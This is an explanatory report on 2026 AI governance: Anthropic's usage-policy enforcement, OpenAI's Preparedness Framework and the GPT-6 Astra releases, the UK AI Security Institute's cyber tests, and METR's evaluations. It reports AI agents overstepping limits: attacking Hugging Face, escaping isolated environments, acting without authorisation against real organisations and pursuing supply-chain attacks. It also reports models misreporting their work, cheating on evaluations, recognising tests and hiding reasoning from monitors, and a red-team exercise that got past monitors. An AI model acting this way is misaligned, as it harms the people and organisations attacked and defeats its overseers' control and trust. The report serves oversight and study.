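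Anthropic reversed about 4% of the bans that users appealed in late 2024, 3% in late 2025 and almost 11% (42,000) in the first half of 2026. Either the company made more mistakes or its reviewers became more lenient. The reversals are under 0.4% of all bans, but this doesn't measure the error rate, because few banned users appeal and a wrongly banned person may give up. Reviewing a random sample of bans again would give a proper estimate.

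The rules on child sexual abuse material need far less judgement, partly because files can be matched against databases of known images, and no such database exists for self-harm. In the same half-year Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against the databases, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images.

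### Rewriting the rules each year

Anthropic revises the policy annually, and the version in force since 12 November 2026 reflects what the policy team learned from enforcement. The company had seen state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the rules already banned this but were scattered across four sections, so the team gathered them into one. The new section also covers networks of fake sites meant to influence the answers of search engines and AI systems. Rijo (2026) highlighted this change for marketers in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*.

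Anthropic also loosened a rule, dropping its blanket ban on personalised voter targeting. Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) explains that the ban could have blocked harmless work, such as translating voter guides or telling voters how to correct a problem with their ballot. Only the policy team could fix this, because those conversations broke the rule as written and a better classifier would still have flagged them.

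The revision also specifies the high-risk uses, which include assessing or treating a mental health condition. A firm that builds a counselling app on Claude must have a qualified person review the model's recommendations before they reach the patient. The law firm Marks & Clerk warns in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) that a company with a customer-facing chatbot may have to answer for what its users do with it. A reviewer at a company like Mastercard therefore has to read the supplier's policy as well as her company's.

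### Objections to the system

Anthropic writes the rules, decides who has broken them and hears the appeals. No AI Lockout complains that ordinary users have only "a form and silence", while a public post can sometimes make a platform look again. Anthropic warns that replies to appeals are slower than usual. It may agree different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and the policy mentions no outside check on that judgement.

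Anthropic has outside advisers, publishes figures and revises the policy each year using customers' feedback. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires it to report on its moderation, though only for certain features of Claude.ai. These measures make the system easier to criticise, but none of them lets an outsider reverse a decision. Anthropic could meet part of the objection without waiting for a regulator by separating the people who hear appeals from the team that issued the bans.

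The other complaint comes from people whose legitimate work the safeguards block. Under Anthropic's policy, a block is not in itself evidence of a violation, and security and life sciences researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards. The company reports that Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless test requests about suicide and self-harm. That figure covers the model's replies to single messages that Anthropic wrote, so it leaves out wrongful bans and the messier requests of real users. Neither of the policy's two verification programmes would help a novelist whose chapter keeps triggering the self-harm banner, but she can dismiss the banner and keep writing.

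## Deciding whether to release a model: OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

Before a usage policy like Anthropic's can govern how people use a model, the developer must decide whether to release the model and what protection it needs first. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published several accounts of one such decision in 2026, after its tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra, then in development, might be able to break into well-protected computer systems by itself.

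OpenAI sets out the procedure in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Version 2 covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. It deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

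Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates an unprecedented danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a High model before releasing it, and for a Critical model while still developing it.

Constantin (2026) reported in August that the framework would change, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI still applied the same areas and thresholds to a model it released in November.

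### From threat model to recommendation

The work starts with people who model threats. They describe, step by step, how someone could use an AI system to cause severe harm, and they propose the thresholds. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its staff can measure it and there is a plausible way it could lead to severe harm. The harm must also be something nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria.

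Evaluators turn the thresholds into tests. Each automated test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. When that evidence isn't enough, evaluators do a "deep dive", which can include laboratory studies and attacks by human experts. They have to draw out as much of the model's capability as a determined attacker would, so they test a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may find better techniques after release. The evaluators put the results of the automated tests in a Capabilities Report.

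Safeguards engineers prepare for harm from malicious users and from models that do damage nobody asked for. They list the ways each kind of harm could happen, match safeguards to them and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work. Their Safeguards Report covers this work and the risk that remains. In an earlier account of its teams, OpenAI (2025) said that the staff who enforce its usage policies pass what they learn back to the researchers.

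Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several functions. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can ask for more tests or recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards.

| Who | What they pass on | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modellers | Threat model with thresholds | Safety Advisory Group |
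| Evaluators | Capabilities Report | Safety Advisory Group |
| Safeguards engineers | Safeguards Report | Safety Advisory Group |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommendation | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI's leadership | Final decision | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions |

Like Mastercard's council, the group only advises, and OpenAI's executives can reject its recommendations. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* notes that the 2025 framework does not name the group's members. The board committee is more visible. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair in 2024, when chief executive Sam Altman left the committee.

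The procedure also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

### Four weeks in August

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and the views of experts. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, in which the model uses tools and acts on its own.

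OpenAI was already under pressure over security because in July its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Astra was not involved. The company then paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitors.

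The same post describes staff who, unlike the advisory group, have the power to stop work. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This power covers training runs and tests, but the executives still decide on releases.

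OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The evidence came in stages:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write working attacks from known security flaws. But the flaws were already public, so Astra might have seen them in training.
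- OpenAI's evaluators then built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- Experts set it to work on a hardened browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

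In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past Astra, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers and on monitoring accounts it considers risky. Another test gave the models the hardest tasks from the kind of exercise that had led to the Hugging Face attack, along with a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

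That is an impressive difference, but OpenAI designed the test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. On 3 September the company released Astra but restricted its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, planning to extend them later to people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also stop legitimate work.

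### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI seems to have followed a less strict instruction for Astra. It paused part of the work and continued the rest under tighter controls.

OpenAI could defend this by arguing that the halt never came into force, because it had already met the halt's condition. On 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical threshold, and it set out stricter controls the same day. By the time it made the designation, it believed the safeguards were sufficient.

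OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but on 18 August it was still describing the update as future work. It therefore had to decide what a Critical model needs while it was developing one and knew how much time each requirement would take. A standard written in 2025 would have been harder to adjust to suit the launch. This is partly a staffing problem, because someone has to write the next standard while the current model still seems safe, and that work doesn't help any product ship.

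### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

In late September OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Hale (2026) reported on 29 September in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

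Both reasons concern the model's behavior rather than a capability threshold. Although GPT-6 Astra was capable of serious attacks, OpenAI had released it because the company believed its safeguards would contain them. In a Safeguards Report, OpenAI can argue that a model reliably follows instructions, but GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior weakened that argument. The same faults made it a worse product, since companies don't want to pay for an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports the results. The decision therefore reveals little about what OpenAI does when safety and sales conflict.

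In September a model reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to ANI's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety findings. The model is Critical for cybersecurity and is the first that OpenAI has released to customers at the High threshold for AI self-improvement. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better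 at hiding its reasoning from monitors.

OpenAI gave poor reporting as one of its reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra makes sense if GPT-6.1 Astra was clearly worse at reporting, but would suggest a lower standard if it was not. OpenAI deserves some credit for making this question possible by publishing the comparison with GPT-6 Astra.

The day after the release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model must now pass one safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another to reach customers. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions. This wording is looser than the 2025 text, under which every covered model's Capabilities Report goes to the group, but it may only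 mean that the group skips routine reviews between stages.

### Explaining a test result to executives and the public

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that OpenAI advertised in December 2025 for a head of preparedness to run the framework and lead its technical strategy. Whoever has that job must understand the tests well enough to question them. They must also be able to tell executives what the results mean for a launch, because an executive can't decide on a release from a list of browser flaws. The 2026 safety communication listings mentioned earlier divide the explaining between two audiences, OpenAI's own leaders and the public. The listings are evidence of what the company wanted, and the Astra documents show some of the work itself.

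The cybersecurity threshold is written for specialists. A model can meet it by producing, without human guidance, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against a wide range of "hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker.) For the public, OpenAI wrote that Astra could find "previously unknown security flaws" and exploit them in "many well-protected systems". This version is much easier to read and roughly accurate, but it omits the word "critical", so a reader might think of a well-defended online shop when the threshold is about systems like power grids and hospitals.

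Executives need a different version that mostly sets out their choices. In an invented example, the head of preparedness might write: "Astra can break into systems as well defended as ours. We can release it next week with the cyber features limited to testers, which will annoy some paying customers, or hold it for a month and test the filters again. The team doesn't expect another month of testing to find much, but two people disagree, and their reasons are attached." The last sentence matters most, because a writer who hides a disagreement makes the decision for the executives without telling them.

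In May 2026 OpenAI published a document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which connects its safety practices to California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI defines the EU's term "systemic risk" to include risks of the severe harm its existing framework covers, so its staff can use one set of tests for several legal duties.

The main public document is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes tests by outside evaluators, among them the UK government's AI Security Institute. Someone has to maintain the card after launch. On 22 September the company noted that it had changed some of its tests and added Astra's new results, and a week later it added an appendix about always-on agents built on the model. The card's lead writer was David Robinson, who later resigned.

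### Dissolved teams and departing staff

Several OpenAI teams that did this kind of work no longer exist. In 2024 the company dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led it, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* adds that the team reportedly never received the 20% of computing power the company had promised it. OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team and, in February 2026, its Mission Alignment team, according to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026).

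Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety into its research organisation in July 2026 and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists other departures, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that she was leading the Safety Advisory Group. She left in July, weeks before the company faced its first Critical model, though she may already have handed over the group.

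The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that specialists in separate areas now do the work, and mainly dispute whether they still form a team.

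Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model is Critical, and OpenAI has not reported closing the group. The Next Web argues that a named team used to own this decision. Placing risk specialists close to the engineers affects the quality of the reports the group receives. The specialists get better information and an earlier chance to object, but the risks they study overlap. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model that is good at cyberattacks and can act alone for long periods could disable the safeguards against every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist in one team and a self-improvement specialist in another could each find an acceptable result and miss the combination.

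### Can advisers without a veto change a decision?

The best argument that the group can influence a release is that its advice is hard to reject. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. An executive who overrules the group leaves a record that the board committee, and possibly a court, can read. The group also uses thresholds that OpenAI published long before Astra, when no launch depended on them. In August the company accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. It then limited Astra's cyber abilities and later gave up a planned release, even though competitors were close behind.

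None of that shows that the group persuaded anyone. OpenAI's three posts between 7 August and 1 September do not mention it, and The Next Web points out that the company has not said who made the August decision. The executives might have ordered the same pause without any advisers, because they had their own reasons to be careful after the Hugging Face attack. Members of Congress were demanding answers, and a second attack would have been embarrassing for a company preparing to go public.

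People who think commercial pressure decides whether a model is released can point to the closed teams and the speed of the process. OpenAI took 27 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to releasing it. It released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on the main business. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over 80 alleged incidents and accused it of putting growth before safety. OpenAI can still contest the allegations in court.

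The departures are weaker evidence than they look. Some people who left, like Leike, named safety as the reason, but OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer and other commercial executives in the same period. Several people may have left because they disliked the repeated reorganisations. The team closures are better evidence because the company decided on them, although members of those teams often continued similar work elsewhere in OpenAI.

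Both explanations fit OpenAI's record, in which safety concerns have delayed models by days or weeks. GPT-6.1 Astra was never released, but its replacement came out within two months. None of these cases shows whether the advisers could hold back a model for a year when executives badly wanted to release it. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing the group's recommendation next to the executives' decision for each major model, with the dangerous details removed.

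Outsiders may soon see more of the process. In November OpenAI agreed to give four independent evaluators access to its internal systems, including unreleased models and discussions with its researchers. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended. The evaluators can report what they find, but ITPro's account of the agreements mentions no vote for them on whether a model is released.

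## Testing models for a government: the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), employs evaluators who work for the government, whereas OpenAI's evaluators report to colleagues at the company that wants to sell the model. The institute tests leading models before and after release, briefs British and allied officials, and funds outside research on making AI safer. It also advises developers, but it can't stop a release.

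The UK government launched the AI Security Institute at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in 2023. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. It has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

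### Teams and pay

In October 2026, the AI Security Institute listed openings on teams including cyber and autonomous systems, chemical and biological risks, alignment (whether models behave as intended), human influence, and red teaming. It was also looking for a research director.

Technical staff get a civil service salary plus a "technical allowance". The institute gave these figures in an August 2026 advertisement:

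| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The allowance is paid as salary and staff can spend it however they like, but the institute's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. At level 4 the contribution is about £13,700 a year. It would be at least £24,600 if it applied to the whole salary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector.

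### Four jobs and their weeks

No public source describes a staff member's week at the institute. The middle column below lists duties taken from job advertisements and the institute's accounts of its tests, and the last column is a guess at what those duties involve during a cyber test.

| Job | Main work | A likely task that week |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | Builds the systems that experiments run on | Finds out why an attempt crashed overnight and restarts it |
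| Research scientist | Designs experiments, analyses results, writes reports | Reads the record of a suspiciously quick success |
| Subject expert | Designs realistic tasks and judges how long they take a person | Works through a new task while a colleague times it |
| Delivery official | Sets the scope and order of the work, removes obstacles, deals with other departments | Agrees with the team which test to drop when a model arrives late |

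The research engineer and research scientist jobs overlap so much that the AI Security Institute advertised them together in 2026, as *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, and asked applicants which way they lean. The scientist has to be able to find the flaws in a safety claim, and may review a developer's safety case before the developer decides on deployment. The advertised work may also include explaining technical findings to officials, so the institute does not leave translation entirely to policy staff. An engineer's day-to-day work depends heavily on the team. For example, the institute's *Research Engineer* advertisement for the team that studies effects on society lists, as a possible project, building an experiment in which several people and AI systems talk and play a game together.

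The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* describes a delivery job for someone who can turn "we should probably look into X" into a plan with milestones. They don't need to be a machine learning researcher but must know enough to recommend stopping a piece of work. The job requires security clearance, which normally requires five years' UK residence. The institute says technical recruits can be of almost any nationality, while non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. The sources contain the least information about the institute's policy analysts, except that some came from the Prime Minister's office and the national security services.

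The institute's descriptions of its methods mention subject experts more than its job advertisements do. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of its short cyber tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, notes that the estimates could be too high or too low and that other experts might have been faster or slower than those timed.

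### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the institute tested the model before deployment. The evaluators had no right to a copy, so they first needed Anthropic's agreement. The institute's two posts on the evaluation don't include the terms of that agreement. At a minimum, the two sides must settle which version of the model the evaluators get and whether its safeguards are on, because both can change the result.

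The institute had already built its main test, "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attacker starts with a foothold and must take control of the whole system. Its staff divided the attack into 32 steps and estimated that a skilled person would need 20 hours to complete them. Counting completed steps lets the institute compare models that don't finish, and no model had finished before Mythos Preview.

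The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports ten attempts by the model to attack a simulated network, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview finished three of the attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, each of which tests a single hacking skill. It failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. The institute pointed out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial part.

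Someone then has to read what the model did, because its score may be too high if it reached the goal through a loophole in the test, or too low if the test broke. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has since released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. The institute did not describe how it checked the Mythos Preview attempts.

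Running the attempts is itself risky, so an engineer who builds a test network also has to keep the model inside it. Later in 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's routine cyber tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report and tightened its security. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install).

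Evaluators have to limit their conclusions to what the test supports. In April the institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. It did not claim that the model could break into a well-defended network. The institute also gave businesses ordinary advice, such as installing updates and keeping logs, and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence.

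The institute shares its findings with officials, and with developers to inform their decisions. There is no public account of how it briefed ministers on Mythos Preview, but a briefing from later in the year is better documented. The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to the Prime Minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which his office published on 30 November. That day Burnham told a committee of MPs that the institute believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also told them that the institute was not certain, a caveat that evaluators can't count on politicians to repeat. The next day the institute published new cyber results, which it had already shared with him, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

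### What ten attempts can tell a minister

In May the institute tested a later saved version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview and also reported results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

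The true rate is how often the model would finish if the institute could repeat the same test, with the same budget, without limit. The institute did not publish the intervals. They come from Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples. If *p* is the share of attempts finished, *n* the number of attempts and *z* 1.96, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

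Across many such tests, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

A minister who hears that a model succeeded in three of ten attempts in April and six of ten in May will probably conclude that it became twice as good in a month. An evaluator has to explain that ten attempts with each version can't show that. The intervals for the two success rates overlap between 31% and 60%, so both versions could have the same true rate. Overlapping intervals can still come from a real difference, but if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The institute would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

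The newer version is probably better, because it also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which the April version never did. An accurate summary for a minister would be that the model has probably improved, but by an unknown amount. GPT-5.5 and the April version have identical scores, but this doesn't show that they are equally capable.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the minister has to decide. She doesn't need to know whether the rate is 30% or 60% to warn businesses with weak defences. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Even at 11%, the bottom of the April interval, ten attempts would give about a 69% chance, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. The uncertainty matters a great deal when judging a claim that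 AI hacking ability is doubling every few months, and evidence from many models and tasks is better for that than one pair of scores.

Running more or longer attempts costs more money. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so the April result is a minimum. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the institute advises always reading a cyber result together with its computing budget. The institute has also released a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are stable, which should help it spend a fixed budget on the attempts that matter.

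### What the simulated network leaves out

"The Last Ones" had no security staff looking for intruders and no defensive software. Actions that would have set off alarms in a real company carried no penalty. The model also began inside the network, so the test did not measure whether it could get in. These conditions made the test easier than a real attack, but the token limit made it harder, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

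The institute said in April that it would build networks with active defences, because tests without them would soon fail to distinguish between the best models. Its next range, Zero Energy, imitates a company with sensitive research, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to build and that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in tokens.

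That result is far more convincing than three out of ten, since the same method gives an interval of 76% to 100%. But it describes one particular set-up. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute's admission that a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than it intended, though it gave them no passwords. The institute also excluded one GPT-6 Astra attempt that an unrelated fault had cut short, and reported 11 successes from 11 completed attempts. The exclusion was reasonable, and the institute disclosed it.

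According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, Zero Energy still had no team monitoring the network and responding, so the most important gap in the Mythos Preview test remains open eight months later. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the evaluators switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same performance. The National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

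### Access that depends on goodwill

The institute can ask a developer for an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or a record of the model's reasoning. It has received all of these, but it can't require developers to provide them. Independent evaluators outside government also have to negotiate access, while the European AI Office has legal powers to demand it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain would have to legislate to give the institute such powers.

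The weakness became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which matches the time between press reports of the request on 24 September and of its reversal on 11 October. The real gap was probably longer, because the institute's director had told a parliamentary committee about the missing model earlier in September.

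Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, responded by writing to the committee that "trusted relationships" let the institute test a range of models that represent jumps across the industry. He added that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. This is a fair defence of the arrangement as a way to follow the general trend. It is less reassuring about any particular model, because a developer may withhold the one ministers most need to know about.

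Another worry is that an institute which depends on developers' goodwill will avoid publishing findings that annoy them. The UK institute's record with OpenAI is some evidence against this. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. But the institute published its finding about GPT-6 Astra more than three weeks after that model's release, and outsiders can't know what it has chosen not to publish. A public list of every model it tested, with the date of each test and the developer's conditions on publication, would partly address the worry without exposing anything dangerous.

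A British law might not have prevented the September interruption, because the pressure came from the developers' own government. Under such a law, an American company would have had to choose between a British legal duty and a White House request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest giving the institute more work that does not need early access, such as helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers and developing Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. That would make the institute less vulnerable to such interruptions, but it would not reveal what an unreleased model can do, and it would give more work to the technical staff, whom they already warn against overstretching.

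## Measuring and investigating from outside: METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a non-profit that tests leading AI models to find out whether their developers might lose control of them. It is an independent evaluator, meaning that neither a developer nor a government employs its staff. Like the UK's institute, it can see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

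Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she believed that a neutral third party should develop the tests, and that she could argue for safety better from outside the company. METR had 20 employees in early 2024 and now lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff.

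### Money, jobs and hiring

METR is funded by donations, including some from the UK institute, and earns a little by advising the European AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies and from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. In 2024 it spent $8.2 million, according to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

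The technical staff build tasks for AI agents, run the agents on them and interpret the results. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers the spring of 2026, when they set eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. One researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher got past the monitors with modest effort, but monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. Other staff maintain Hawk, METR's free platform for running tests at scale. On the policy side, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026.

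Secrecy affects daily work at METR. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

According to METR's *Careers* page, applicants may face a coding screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial of about two days. METR pays for the tests and the trial. It also promises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies, which is expensive for a charity. In 2024 it paid the technical staff named in its tax filing between about $145,000 and $244,000, and some received additional pay from a related organisation. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that the main limit on its work was hiring excellent researchers and engineers,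 partly because pay at AI companies was rising.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon does not measure how long the model runs. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes.

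METR starts with a set of software tasks and gives each one a human time, either by timing skilled people or by estimating how long they would take. It then runs the model on each task several times and records whether it succeeds. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. If *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

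The estimate depends most on tasks near and above the horizon. These tasks also take people longest, so they are expensive to time and METR has few of them.

### One model, three answers

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI supplied the finished model and a version without its usual safeguards, and let METR read the model's reasoning.

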